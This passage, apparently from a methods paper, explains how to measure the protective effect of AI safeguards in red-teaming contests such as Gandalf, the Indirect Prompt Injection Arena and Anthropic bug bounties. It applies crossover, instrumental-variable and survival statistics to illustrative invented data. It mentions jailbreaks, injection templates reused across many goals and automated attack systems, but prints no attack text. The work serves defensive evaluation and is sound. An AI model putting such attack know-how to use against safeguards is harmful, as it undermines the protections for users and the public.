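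For these reasons, Pfister and colleagues say they can assess only the security that each C level adds to level B. In the invented contest with 400 attackers, the matching figure is 120 out of 180, the share of people who broke the open lane but were stopped by the safeguard. Nobody in Gandalf corresponds to the 20 who broke only the guarded lane, because a player who failed at B never saw a C level. The trial therefore gives no evidence of how a C level would perform against people who can't beat B. It also never randomised whether a safeguard was on or off.

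The cleanest comparison uses only each player's first C level. Among players who had passed B with a given model and setup, that level was chosen at random from C1, C2 and C3. Players who reached a second C level had already beaten one and had more practice.

Pfister and colleagues report the average number of levels a player solved, which avoids the survivor problem because it counts people from the start. With GPT-4, the average was 1.73 in the general setup, 1.37 in the topic setup and 1.28 in the summarisation setup. Because the setups were assigned at random, this is good evidence that narrower applications were harder to attack, although it doesn't show at which level the difference arose.

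### What random assignment identifies

Randomly assigning people to the open or the guarded lane makes the two groups alike on average in skill, patience and everything else that existed beforehand. The difference between their success rates is therefore an unbiased estimate of the average protective effect for people like them. This average effect is identified, meaning that unlimited data would reveal it exactly. The number of people who would break only one of the lanes would still be unknown.

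The estimated effect depends on how the safeguard was built and presented. Gandalf's players read a short description of each level that hinted at its safeguard, which may have changed what they tried or how long they stayed. Pfister and colleagues put more work into the long instruction than into the checker. Randomisation can therefore show that this long instruction worked better than this checker, but not that instructions generally work better than checkers.

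People may also ignore their assignment or leave. Intention-to-treat analysis, a standard method in medical trials, counts everyone in the group to which chance sent them, whatever they did next:

effect = breaks in the open group ÷ people sent to the open lane − breaks in the guarded group ÷ people sent to the guarded lane.

Here each person counts as at most one break. In a hypothetical trial, 1,000 people are randomly assigned to each lane. In the open lane, 900 attack and 360 succeed. In the guarded lane, many leave after reading the description, so only 600 attack, and 180 succeed.

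| | Open lane | Guarded lane | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success among people who attacked | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| Success among everyone sent there | 36% | 18% | 18 points |

The 10-point difference compares groups that are no longer alike. If the least confident people left the guarded lane, those who stayed were better than average, and the figure understates the protection. The 18-point difference keeps the benefit of randomisation, but it includes the safeguard's effect in discouraging people as well as in stopping them. That may be the right quantity for a company whose attackers can give up and go elsewhere. It would overstate the protection if contestants leave for a more enjoyable game while real attackers have strong reasons to stay.

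Gandalf's attacker failure rate is close to an intention-to-treat measure within a level, because a player who stops without getting the password counts as a failure. The rate probably excludes anyone who read a level's description and left without typing, since the data consist of prompts and guesses.

### A random default as a nudge

Contestants may resent being told which lane to attack, but organisers can still nudge them at random. The Arena did this by preselecting the model whose false name came first in the alphabet. Dziemian and colleagues introduced this default to reduce selection bias and did not use it to estimate effects. In a contest with paired lanes, though, a random default could serve as an instrument, meaning something that changes which lane people attack but affects their results in no other way.

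Suppose that 2,000 people enter a contest, and the site preselects the open lane for half of them and the guarded lane for the other half. A person succeeds by achieving the goal within ten attempts in the first lane they attack. The open lane is attacked first by 70% of people with the open default and 30% of people with the guarded default, so the default shifts the first choice by 40 percentage points. The success rate is 34% with the open default and 26% with the guarded default, a difference of 8 percentage points.

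The default can have caused this difference only through the people whose choice it changed. They make up 40% of each group, so the effect on them must be

8 points ÷ 0.40 = 20 points.

The economists Guido Imbens and Joshua Angrist showed in 1994 when this calculation is valid and whose effect it measures. They called the result a local average treatment effect because it applies only to the people whose treatment the instrument changes. The following mix of people would produce the invented results.

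| Kind of person | Share | Success in the open lane | Success in the guarded lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the default | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Always picks the open lane | 30% | 25% | Unknown |
| Always picks the guarded lane | 30% | Unknown | 35% |

The analyst can reconstruct all the known figures. For example, anyone who attacks the open lane when the default is the guarded one is someone who always picks the open lane, and 25% of these people succeed. In this contest, the people who insist on the guarded lane are strong attackers, so a plain comparison of first choices would find success rates of 31% in the open lane and 29% in the guarded one, making the safeguard seem nearly useless.

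The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The default is truly random and changes many people's first choice. If it moved only 5% of them, any small chance difference in success would be multiplied by 20.
- It affects success only by changing the first lane attacked. This would fail if people took the preselected lane as a hint about where they would do well. It would also fail if the outcome included later breaks in the other lane, since time spent in the first would then matter.
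- Nobody does the opposite of what the default suggests. Suppose 45% of people follow it and gain 20 points from an open lane, while 5% defy it and gain 60. The formula gives 15 points, which is less than the effect on either group.
- One person's default does not change another person's results, for instance through shared attacks.

Even if these assumptions all hold, the estimate is imprecise. With 1,000 people per default, the 95% margin of error on the 8 points is about plus or minus 4 points, so the effect on people who follow the default could be from about 10 to 30 points. With the Arena's 464 participants split between two defaults, the range would be roughly −1 to 41 points. The estimate also leaves out people with firm preferences, who may include many of the most active contestants.

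### Bounds when people choose freely

Without a random assignment or nudge, an analyst can still calculate the smallest and largest protective effects possible by filling in each missing result with its most extreme possible values. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach.

If we ignore the defaults, the data from the same 2,000 people give only a range for each lane's success rate. Half attacked the open lane first, and 31% of them succeeded. If the other half had attacked it, anywhere from 0% to 100% of them could have succeeded, so the success rate for everyone in the open lane lies between 15.5% and 65.5%. The same reasoning gives 14.5% to 64.5% for the guarded lane. The safeguard could therefore do anything from lowering success by 51 points to raising it by 49.

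For a yes-or-no outcome, a range calculated this way is always 100 percentage points wide and always includes zero. More participants won't narrow it, because the width comes from missing results rather than chance. Only further assumptions or a better design will narrow it.

| What the analyst uses | Possible effect on everyone |
|---|---|
| Free choice, no further assumptions | −49 to 51 points |
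| Free choice; people who pick the guarded lane are at least as skilled | 2 to 51 points |
| Free choice; people who pick the open lane are at least as skilled | −49 to 2 points |
| Free choice; the safeguard never helps an attacker | 0 to 51 points |
| Random default, with the assumptions above | −25 to 35 points |
| Random default; the safeguard never helps an attacker | 8 to 35 points |

In the second and third rows, "skilled" attackers are those who would have at least as high an average success rate as the other group in either lane. The 2 points in those rows are the raw difference between 31% and 29%. That is the safeguard's smallest possible effect if stronger attackers prefer the guarded lane, and its largest if they prefer the open one. Evidence about which attackers choose which lane, such as entrants' records in earlier contests, can therefore be more useful than thousands of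 extra attempts.

A safeguard may introduce a weakness of its own, so the assumption that it never helps an attacker can be wrong. The random default gives a narrower range because only the 60% of people who ignore it have a missing result. Combined with that assumption, it would show that the safeguard protects by at least 8 points on average, but would leave considerable doubt about how much.

### From volunteers to real attackers

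Companies want to know how a safeguard will perform against people who don't enter contests. Statisticians use the term "transport" for applying an estimate from one population to another. If contestants differ from the other population only in their mix of skill, the analyst can estimate the effect at each skill level and reweight the results to match that population's mix.

In a hypothetical contest, 80% of entrants are beginners, who succeed 20% of the time in the open lane and 5% in the guarded one. The rest are experts, who succeed 80% of the time in the open lane and 60% in the guarded one. Overall, the safeguard halves the success rate, from 32% to 16%. If 80% of real attackers were experts, it would lower their success rate from 68% to 49%. That drop is slightly larger in percentage points (19 instead of 16), but the relative reduction is only 28%. A contest full of beginners can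 therefore overstate the relative reduction to expect among real attackers, even when the comparison between lanes is fair.

Reweighting works only if the contest included every important kind of attacker and if equally skilled people behave the same way in the contest as in real attacks. The second condition is doubtful because motives differ. A contestant may want as many breaks as possible before the closing date, while a criminal may need only one. The criminal may also make fewer attempts to avoid detection, or more if they have months to spend, so the direction of the error is unknown.

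Attackers also differ in their resources. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign in which suspected state-sponsored attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to do most of the work of attacking roughly thirty organisations. Criminal groups and hacktivists now run similar campaigns. A contest among human volunteers may include few attackers who automate this much of their work, so its results may not show how well a safeguard would hold up against those who do.

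*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) is the largest published comparison of manual and automated attackers. It covers 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a site with 30 challenges that involve attacking language models. Users solved 69.5% of the challenges they attacked with some automation and 47.6% of those they attacked only by hand. This 22-point gap is not a reliable measure of what automation adds, because users chose when to automate, and did so in only about 5% of cases.

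That difference includes several selection effects. People who can write an attack program are probably more skilled to begin with, and those who bother to write one are more determined, which exaggerates the benefit of automation. The researchers' labelling method exaggerates it further. They started by labelling sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, so someone who tried twice and lost interest was counted as a manual failure. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8, so much of the 22-point difference may be due to persistence.

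Other selection effects bias the comparison against automation. Mulla and colleagues point out that people seldom write a program for a challenge they can solve by hand in five minutes, so automation was concentrated on the harder challenges. This also helps to explain why successful manual attackers were faster, with a median of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 for automated ones. Of the 347 user-challenge pairs in the "automated" group, 187 also involved manual sessions. These mixed pairs had a success rate of 63.1%, compared with 76.9% for the purely automated ones. People may have turned to a second method only when the first had failed, so this gap doesn't show that human involvement lowers the success rate.

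More recent evidence leaves much less doubt that automated attackers can beat volunteers. Anthropic runs bug bounties, which pay outsiders for working attacks, but its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) explains that the company might need to stop attackers more sophisticated than the bounties could simulate. Anthropic therefore set out to build an internal method that could find more than the hundreds of participants combined. In October 2026 it reported that it had succeeded, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September.

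Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) compares an Anthropic system with human bounty participants on 24 combinations of eight challenges and three generations of classifiers. The system did better than the best human submission in 23 combinations and equalled it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had stayed open for weeks or months. 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026) calls the system Anvil and describes the human effort in one bounty, where testers spent 430 hours over seven weeks. They found a severe jailbreak for one of eight questions and weaker ones for three more. In a separate test of information leaks, Anvil needed 435 requests to find its first substantial leak, compared with about 102,200 for human experts.

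Bounty participants chose whether to enter and how long to work, so these results don't measure what people and machines would achieve with equal effort. But a company that had relied on the volunteers alone would have underestimated what a well-equipped attacker could do to its classifiers. The biological-weapons comparison also covered only guarded systems. Without Anvil's results against the same models with the classifiers off, nobody can calculate how much the classifiers slow it down, or whether they protect less against automated attackers than against people. Organisers could find out by running such a system alongside the human entrants in both lanes of a paired contest, with a fixed budget in each lane.

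## When attackers stop trying

An automated attack program uses its whole budget, but people stop when they succeed, lose hope or get bored. A safeguard can affect all three, so it partly determines the number of attempts, which is the denominator of the attack success rate.

In a hypothetical contest, organisers randomly assign 1,000 people to attack a system without a safeguard and another 1,000 to attack it with the safeguard. Each group has 200 experts and 800 beginners. Without the safeguard, an expert has a 20% chance of success per attempt and a beginner has a 1% chance. The safeguard halves both chances. Everyone has the same goal and can make up to ten attempts, but stops after succeeding once.

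| | Breaks | Attempts | Success per attempt | Share of people who succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open lane, nobody gives up | 255 | 8,542 | 3.0% | 25.5% |
| Guarded lane, nobody gives up | 169 | 9,125 | 1.9% | 16.9% |
| Guarded lane, beginners give up after three failures | 142 | 3,691 | 3.9% | 14.2% |

The safeguard halves every attacker's chances, but success per attempt falls by only 38%, even if nobody gives up. In the open lane, most experts succeed early and stop, so they make only 893 attempts between them. In the guarded lane, they keep trying for longer and make 1,303 attempts, which raises the average success rate there.

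If beginners give up after three failures, they never make thousands of attempts that would nearly all have failed. The success rate per attempt is then higher with the safeguard than without it, so the safeguard seems to help attackers, even though it reduced the number of people who got through from 255 to 142.

People also leave for reasons unrelated to the safeguard. Some Gandalf players failed even at level A, which had no safeguard. Most players solved it in one or two prompts, so Pfister and colleagues think those who failed had misunderstood the game or lost interest. They also worried that a much stronger model would discourage people from playing, though they did not test this extensively.

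### Survival curves and hazards

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event, such as a death or a relapse. For a contest, the event is an attacker's first break, and we can measure time in attempts. The survival curve S(k) is the share of attackers who would still have no break after k attempts. The hazard h(k) is the chance of a break at attempt k among people who have not succeeded before. The two are linked by

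S(k) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(k)).

In the open lane above, 48 of the 1,000 attackers succeed on the first attempt and about 40 of the remaining 952 on the second. The hazards are 4.8% and 4.2%, so S(2) = 0.952 × 0.958, or 91.2%. This product of one minus each observed hazard is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, the standard estimate of a survival curve.

This method can use data from people who never succeed. Someone who leaves after six failures counts in the first six hazards but not in later ones. Statisticians call such a person censored, because we know only that they would have needed more than six attempts to break the safeguard.

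An average over successful attackers leaves out everyone who gave up without succeeding, which can make a well-defended level look easy to beat. With GPT-4o-mini in Gandalf's summarisation setup, successful players needed an average of 9.8 attacks at level B but only 2.0 at level D, which had the most safeguards. Yet 83% of the players who reached level D failed there, so the 2.0 average probably comes from very few people. In the general setup, nobody beat level D with that model, so there was no average to report.

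### When quitting is informative

The Kaplan–Meier estimate assumes that people who leave would have done as well as those who stay if they had continued. This is reasonable when people leave because the contest closes or their internet connection fails, but doubtful when they leave because they think they can't succeed, since they are often right.

Suppose that half of the remaining beginners leave the guarded lane after five failures. By then 102 of the 1,000 attackers have succeeded, so 898 remain, of whom 390 leave. Among the 508 who stay, 58 succeed in the next five attempts. The estimated share without a break after ten attempts is

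0.898 × (1 − 58/508) = 0.796.

This implies that 20.4% of attackers would succeed within ten attempts, but the true figure is 16.9%. The safeguard looks weaker than it is because the analysis treats the beginners who left as if they were as skilled as the people who stayed, who include all the remaining experts. If half of the remaining experts had left instead, perhaps for a more lucrative target, the estimate would have been 14.8% and the safeguard would have looked too strong.

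This problem is known as informative censoring, and Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins class it as a form of selection bias in *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias*. Whether someone stays in the contest depends on both their lane and their ability. The people who remain can therefore differ in ability between lanes, even if random assignment made the lanes equal at the start.

A safeguard can also end a session itself. Pfister and colleagues used recorded sessions to calculate the effect of locking players out after three flagged prompts. With the combined defenses, this rule would have stopped 75% of the attacks that none of the defenses had caught on their own. The players did not know about the rule, so they had no reason to be more careful. In a contest with such a rule, a locked-out attacker should count as stopped, because the lockout is part of the protection. Treating the attacker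 as censored would mean estimating what they would have achieved without the lockout.

### The selection hidden in hazard ratios

Medical researchers often summarise a treatment's effect as a hazard ratio, which here is the hazard in the guarded lane divided by the hazard in the open one. In a 2010 commentary, Hernán warned that this ratio has a built-in selection bias, even in a randomised trial. The invented contest shows the bias clearly if we remove the ten-attempt limit and assume nobody gives up.

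| | Open lane | Guarded lane |
|---|---|---|
| **Attempt 1** | | |
| Experts | 200 | 200 |
| Beginners | 800 | 800 |
| Expected breaks | 200 × 0.2 + 800 × 0.01 = 48 | 200 × 0.1 + 800 × 0.005 = 24 |
| Hazard | 48 ÷ 1,000 = 4.8% | 24 ÷ 1,000 = 2.4% |
| **Attempt 11** | | |
| Experts without a break | 200 × 0.8^10 = 21.5 | 200 × 0.9^10 = 69.7 |
| Beginners without a break | 800 × 0.99^10 = 723.5 | 800 × 0.995^10 = 760.9 |
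| Expected breaks | 21.5 × 0.2 + 723.5 × 0.01 = 11.5 | 69.7 × 0.1 + 760.9 × 0.005 = 10.8 |
| Hazard | 11.5 ÷ 745.0 = 1.55% | 10.8 ÷ 830.6 = 1.30% |

The safeguard halves every individual's chance of success at each attempt, yet the hazard ratio rises from 0.50 at the first attempt to about 0.84 at the eleventh. The ratio rises because experts succeed and leave sooner in the open lane than in the guarded lane. By the eleventh attempt, most experts in the open lane have succeeded, and experts make up only 3% of the people still trying there, compared with 8% in the guarded lane. An analyst who overlooked this difference might wrongly conclude that attackers had learned to get round the safeguard.

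If the contest continues, the experts in the guarded lane gradually succeed too. The ratio falls to 0.76 at attempt 21 and 0.52 at attempt 51, when nearly everyone left in either lane is a beginner. *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation* (Bartlett, Magirr and Morris, 2026) shows the same pattern in a hypothetical medical trial. The treatment halves the risk for each of two kinds of patient, but the measured ratio starts near 0.5, rises towards 1 and eventually returns to 0.5.

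Statisticians disagree about whether such a ratio measures a causal effect. Martinussen, Vansteelandt and Andersen (2018), in *Subtleties in the interpretation of hazard ratios*, emphasise that the survivors in the two groups are typically not comparable, even in a randomised trial. Bartlett and colleagues accept this but still consider the ratio causal at the population level. In a contest, it would measure how the success rate among people still trying at attempt 11 would change if everyone faced the safeguard. That is a legitimate quantity, but it doesn't measure how much the safeguard helps against any particular attacker.

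The size of the bias is also in dispute. Hernán's example was a trial of hormone therapy in which the hazard ratio fell from 1.81 in the first year to about 0.70 after six years. *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies* (Abrahamowicz, Beauchamp and colleagues, 2025) points out that the later estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. The paper also simulated trials in which some participants were unusually susceptible. When susceptibility raised the hazard no more than fivefold, the bias shrank the logarithm of the overall hazard ratio by less than 20%. The bias was also small when fewer than 15% of participants had the event.

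Contests may well fall outside these reassuring conditions. Breaks in an open lane are often common, and differences in skill may be very large, although the twentyfold gap in our example is an assumption. Results from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena hint at smaller differences in skill. Dziemian and colleagues report that the 50 most active participants had about the same share of the breaks as of the chats, so as a group they succeeded about as often per chat as everyone else. But they may have chosen harder targets, and individuals within both groups may have differed a lot.

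Survival curves avoid the problem because they compare everyone who started. In the invented contest, the safeguard lowers the share of people who succeed within ten attempts from 25.5% to 16.9%, and within 50 attempts from 51.6% to 37.6%. Dumas and Stensrud (2025), in *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice*, recommend such comparisons, and Bartlett and colleagues agree that they may be preferable. Informative quitting can still distort the curves.

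### Frailty models

An analyst who wants to know what the safeguard does to an individual's chances can try to model the differences between attackers. *Survival Models on Unobserved Heterogeneity and their Applications* describes the usual approach, which gives each person an unobserved "frailty" that multiplies their hazard. In a contest, high frailty means high skill:

hazard for attacker i = zᵢ × h₀(k) × r.

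Here zᵢ is the attacker's skill, h₀(k) is the hazard in the open lane for someone with a skill of 1, and r is the safeguard's effect on an individual. The value of r is 1 in the open lane and, in the invented contest, 0.5 in the guarded lane.

Nobody observes zᵢ, so the analyst has to assume how it varies between people. *Analysis of recurrent events in cluster randomised trials* explains that the gamma distribution, a family of curves for positive numbers, is the standard choice because it makes the mathematics easy. It is hard to check whether it fits, so the paper suggests repeating the analysis with a log-normal distribution.

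The choice can change the conclusion. If skill follows a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance θ, and we treat attempts as continuous time, the ratio of the two lanes' hazards is

r × (1 + θH) ÷ (1 + θrH),

where H is the total hazard that someone with a skill of 1 has faced in the open lane so far. With r = 0.5, the ratio is 0.50 at the start, 0.75 when θH reaches 2 and 0.90 when it reaches 8. It keeps rising towards 1, whereas with two fixed skill levels it eventually returns to 0.5. The two models can therefore interpret the same late results very differently.

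Between attempts 1 and 11, the hazard in the open lane fell from 4.8% to 1.55% because the experts succeeded and left. But 1,000 equally skilled people who were all running out of ideas could produce the same figures, and the ratio of 0.84 would then mean that the safeguard really had become less effective. Records of each person's first break at a single goal can't distinguish these explanations, however many people take part. Results from the same people on many goals can help, because a highly skilled person should succeed repeatedly. Models that separate skill from difficulty also rely on this pattern.

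### The Arena's nearly straight lines

For each model in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, Dziemian and colleagues plotted the running total of breaks against the running total of attempts. The lines are roughly straight, so the share of attempts that succeeded stayed about the same throughout the contest. They conclude that even the more robust models remain vulnerable under sustained attack.

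The lines for Gemini 2.5 Pro, SecAlign-70B and Qwen3 VL 235B steepen between about 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found effective strategies and were reusing them. The lines for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 bend at the points where participants discovered templates that worked on many goals and models. SecAlign-70B's line also has a flat stretch, which the organisers attribute to temporary problems with access to the model.

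Reused attacks make the lines harder to interpret. Exact copies of an attack did not count again, but a copy with a few words changed did. One participant produced a group of 63 nearly identical successful attacks, which covered 21 goals and nine models. A line can therefore keep rising at the same rate while people find very few new weaknesses.

A constant overall rate can also hide changes in who is attacking. Suppose that strong attackers make 25% of the early attempts and succeed 9% of the time, while everyone else succeeds 1% of the time. The overall rate is 3%. Later the strong attackers run out of easy goals and their success rate drops to 5%, but many of the others have left, so strong attackers now make half of the attempts. The overall rate is still 3%:

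0.25 × 9% + 0.75 × 1% = 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 1% = 3%.

In the Arena, the organisers also introduced new goals in a second wave, which could have kept the rate up as participants finished the easier ones. The straight lines do support the conclusion that the models' ranking, which stayed largely stable, doesn't depend much on when the contest ended. But they don't show that an individual's chances stayed constant, or that the next 10,000 attempts would produce as many breaks as the last 10,000.

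### Estimating hours of effort

The number of attempts is a crude measure of effort, since one attempt may take ten seconds and another a whole afternoon. Hours spent would be a better measure, but logs record when people send messages, not how long they think beforehand.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe an Anthropic bug bounty for which they invited 405 people to attack a version of Claude guarded by classifiers. They estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours on it, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They calculated the interval with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data to see how much an estimate varies, and calibrated it using participants' own reports of their time. The paper's headline figure is a cautious "over 3,000" hours.

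The upper end of the interval is 2.3 times the lower end, so a figure for hours per break would be at least as uncertain. People may also misremember or exaggerate how long they worked. In a paired contest, an error that affects both lanes equally cancels out in a ratio. But people probably think for longer between attempts when a system keeps refusing them, so a log could omit more of their work in the guarded lane. If a safeguard makes a break take 2.8 times as many attempts, and each attempt takes twice as long, a break takes 5.6 times as many hours.

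### Budgets, pay and dropouts

A fixed budget of attempts makes the lanes easier to compare, but it can't make people use the whole budget. If they have to finish it to qualify for a prize, some will rush their last few attempts.

Paying for effort gives people a reason to continue when success looks unlikely. Sharma and colleagues tied payments to success, as most contests do, so participants who thought they had no chance had little financial reason to go on. A fee for using the full budget in both lanes, plus a bonus for each successful break, would keep more of them trying. Organisers would still need to check for careless attempts made only to collect the fee.

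Analysing results by attacker instead of by attempt gives more realistic margins of error, and the denominator no longer depends on how many times each person tried. For the Arena's tool-use scenarios, Dziemian and colleagues give a success rate of 4.82% with a 95% confidence interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. This narrow interval appears to be based on treating every attempt as independent, although a few dozen people made most of them. Analysing by attacker still doesn't show what the people who dropped out would have achieved had they continued.

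Analysts can give a range for the success rate with full effort, as they can when people choose their own lanes. In the example where 390 beginners left after five failures, 160 of the 1,000 people in the guarded lane succeeded within ten attempts. The success rate with full effort would be 16.0% if all 390 had stayed and failed, and 55.0% if all had stayed and succeeded. The rate in the open lane, where nobody left, was 25.5%, so the safeguard's effect could be anywhere from a 9.5 percentage point decrease in success to a 29.5 point increase.

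It may be reasonable to assume that the people who left would have done no better than those who stayed. The highest possible success rate is then 20.4%, the same as the Kaplan–Meier estimate, and the protective effect is between 5.1 and 9.5 points, a range that includes the true effect of 8.6 points. The assumption would be wrong if the best attackers had left for a better-paying target, so organisers should ask people why they are leaving.

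Without that assumption, the width of the range in percentage points equals the percentage of people who drop out. If a completion fee cut dropouts from 390 to 39, the range would narrow from 39 points to 3.9.

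## What attackers learn in one lane and use in the other

Contestants who attack both lanes use what they learned in the first when they attack the second. They already know how the site works, and they may already have a successful attack. This can make a comparison between the lanes unfair, because their result in the second lane can differ from the one they would have got by starting there.

Attackers learn some things that would help them in either lane, such as what the judge accepts, how the agent behaves and how to write an attempt quickly. Carryover is the effect of work in one lane on the same attacker's later results in the other, most directly when the attacker reuses a particular attack found in the first lane. In the calculations below, practice means the change in results that would follow a session in either lane, and carryover means any further change that depends on which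 lane came first. Either can be negative, since an hour of refusals may leave people tired or discouraged.

### Randomising the order

Medical researchers face the same problem when they give each patient two treatments in turn. In a crossover trial, they randomly assign half the patients to receive treatment A then B, and the other half B then A. Li, Yu and colleagues (2015) explain in *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* that each patient serves as their own control, so the trial needs fewer people than one that gives each patient a single treatment. In a contest, half the attackers would start in the open lane and half in the guarded one.

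In an invented contest, 40% of people break the open lane if they attack it first, and 20% break the guarded lane if they attack that first, so the true protective effect is 20 percentage points. Practice adds 5 points to the success rate in whichever lane people attack second. Carryover adds another 10 points in the open lane for people who attacked the guarded lane first, but only 2 points in the guarded lane for people who attacked the open lane first.

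| Order | Open lane | Guarded lane | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open lane first | 40% | 20 + 5 + 2 = 27% | 13 points |
| Guarded lane first | 40 + 5 + 10 = 55% | 20% | 35 points |
| Average of the two orders | 47.5% | 23.5% | 24 points |

If everyone had attacked the open lane first, the organisers would have measured an effect of only 13 points. Practice lowers the measured difference by 5 points in one order and raises it by 5 in the other, so averaging the two orders cancels the practice effect. But the average is still 4 points too high, because the two carryovers are unequal.

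The general formula follows in three steps. Let E be the true effect, P the practice effect, C(g→o) the carryover from the guarded lane to the open one, and C(o→g) the carryover in the other direction. The expected differences between the open and guarded lanes are

open lane first: E − P − C(o→g)

guarded lane first: E + P + C(g→o)

average: E + ½ × [C(g→o) − C(o→g)].

Koner (2024), in *A scientific review on advances in statistical methods for crossover design*, gives the same result in different notation. If the carryovers were both 10 points, or both 2, they would cancel and the estimate would be correct. If the two values were swapped, the estimate would be 16 points.

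Randomising the order does not make the carryovers equal. In *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs*, Ho and Min (2025) stress that researchers usually can't verify in advance that the carryovers are equal, and show that the usual estimate is a weighted average of the effects in the two periods. In the invented contest, the effect is the correct 20 points in the first period (40% − 20%) and 28 points in the second (55% − 27%), so with equal weights the estimate is 24 points.

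Even without carryover, the effects of practice may not cancel exactly in a crossover. Suppose practice raises everyone's success rate by a fifth, from 40% to 48% in the open lane and from 20% to 24% in the guarded one. The safeguard's effect is then 20 points for newcomers and 24 for people with practice, and a crossover would give an estimate of 22. That is a valid average, but it overstates the effect on newcomers by 2 points.

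### Knowledge doesn't wash out

Medical researchers try to prevent carryover with a washout period, a break long enough for the first treatment to leave the body. This works for many drugs. Koner recommends crossover trials for treatments that relieve a lasting condition, such as migraine or asthma, but not for those that cure it, because a cured patient no longer has the condition for the second treatment to treat. Li and colleagues give the example of a vaccine, which permanently changes the person who receives it.

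A long break between lanes would do little to erase what contestants learned in the first one. They may forget some details after a month, but an attack saved in a file will still work unless somebody has changed the system. A long break would also cause more people to drop out, and Li and colleagues note that dropouts usually do more damage in a crossover trial because a missing result in one period spoils the comparison within that person. If people who start in the guarded lane get discouraged and never reach the open one, those who finish both will be unusually persistent.

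Organisers could instead give each person different goals in the two lanes and randomise which goals go with which lane. An attack written for one goal would then need at least some changes to achieve another. Some carryover would remain, since a single template in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena worked on 21 goals. The analyst also could not compare a person's results on the same goal across the two lanes.

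A warm-up round that measures each person's skill beforehand doesn't solve the problem either. Senn's *The AB/BA crossover* reviews such baseline measurements in medicine and finds that they do not eliminate carryover. They can measure how good somebody was before the contest, but not what that person learned in the first lane.

### Using only the first lane

The safest analysis uses only each attacker's first lane. Nobody has attacked anything before then, so carryover can't affect the result. Ho and Min point out that the first period is equivalent to an ordinary randomised experiment. In the invented contest, this analysis gives the correct answer of 20 points.

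This safety costs precision. A crossover compares people with themselves, which removes the stable differences in skill between them, whereas a comparison of first lanes has to average those differences out over many people. From the variances in Koner's review, we can calculate how many times as many people the first-lane comparison needs for the same margin of error:

2 ÷ (1 − ρ).

Here ρ is the correlation between the same person's results in the two lanes. It is about 0.29 in the earlier invented contest, where 180 of 400 attackers broke the open lane, 80 broke the guarded lane and 60 broke both. To match the crossover's precision, the first-lane comparison would need about 2.8 times as many people, or 1,130 instead of 400. With only 400, its 95% margin of error would be about 9 percentage points, compared with 5 for the crossover.

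The first-lane comparison needs nearly three times as many people as the crossover, but only about 41% more sessions. In the crossover, 400 people attack two lanes each, for 800 sessions, while the first-lane comparison uses 1,130 people for one session each. The first-lane comparison may be more practical if recruiting people is easy but keeping them for a second session is hard. But in a contest where a few dozen experts do most of the attacking, finding nearly three times as many may be impossible.

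Despite carryover, a crossover remains useful for some questions, such as whether the safeguard does anything. If it does nothing, and contestants can't tell which lane has it, the two lanes are the same system, so the carryovers must be equal and the expected estimate is zero. An estimate well away from zero is therefore good evidence that the safeguard changes something, even though carryover may have distorted the estimate's size. Koner describes a similar argument about placebo-controlled drug trials, where a carryover difference is unlikely if the drug has no effect.

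The analyst has to assume something about carryover to say how large the effect is, and can report how much the answer depends on that assumption. If the two carryovers differ by at most 10 points, an estimate of 24 points implies a true effect between 19 and 29, before allowing for chance. People who have run similar contests may be able to justify a narrower range.

### Why testing for carryover first doesn't work

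In 1965 the biostatistician James Grizzle proposed testing for carryover before deciding whether to use the second lane, and for years this two-stage procedure was standard advice. The analyst adds up each person's results in both lanes and compares the totals between the two orders. In the invented crossover, the 100 people who start in the open lane produce 67 successes (40 + 27), and the 100 who start in the guarded lane produce 75 (20 + 55). The gap of 8 is the difference between the carryovers. If the gap is statistically significant, the analyst uses only each person's first lane, and otherwise both.

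The test often misses carryover because differences in skill between people make the totals noisy. With 200 people in each order and a correlation of 0.29, it would miss the 8-point gap about 70% of the time, even at the lenient 10% significance level that Grizzle recommended. The analyst would then usually report a figure near 24 points, believing that the test had ruled out carryover.

A false positive from the test can also lead the analyst to a worse estimate. Suppose that neither the safeguard nor carryover has any effect, but the group starting in the open lane happens to contain better attackers. Its totals will be higher, so the test may falsely indicate carryover. The analyst then switches to the first-lane comparison, where the safeguard appears to work because the better attackers were in the open lane. The crossover estimate would have avoided this error by comparing each attacker's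 results across both lanes.

An analyst who uses a 5% significance threshold expects a useless safeguard to look effective or harmful in 5% of contests. For large contests with a correlation of 0.29, we calculate that the two-stage procedure raises this rate to nearly 8%. Among the contests where the test result leads the analyst to use the first lane, the rate is almost a third.

The statistician Peter Freeman exposed these flaws in 1989. Senn (2022), in *Viewpoint*, calls the procedure unacceptable and regrets that people still use it more than 30 years later. In *The controversy over the AB/BA design*, Senn compares the procedure to medical screening. Doctors who want to screen for a disease have to show how often the test is wrong and what the consequences of those errors are, and advocates of the carryover test had not done this.

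Koner mentions a fix, applying a much stricter threshold (such as 0.5% instead of 5%) after switching to the first lane. This controls false alarms but usually makes the procedure too cautious. Choosing the analysis before seeing any results is simpler.

The totals also can't show what caused a gap between them. The gap could come from carryover, a chance difference in skill between the groups, or a safeguard that works differently against attackers who have had practice. A two-lane crossover produces only four averages, too few to separate these explanations.

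### Randomising again before the second session

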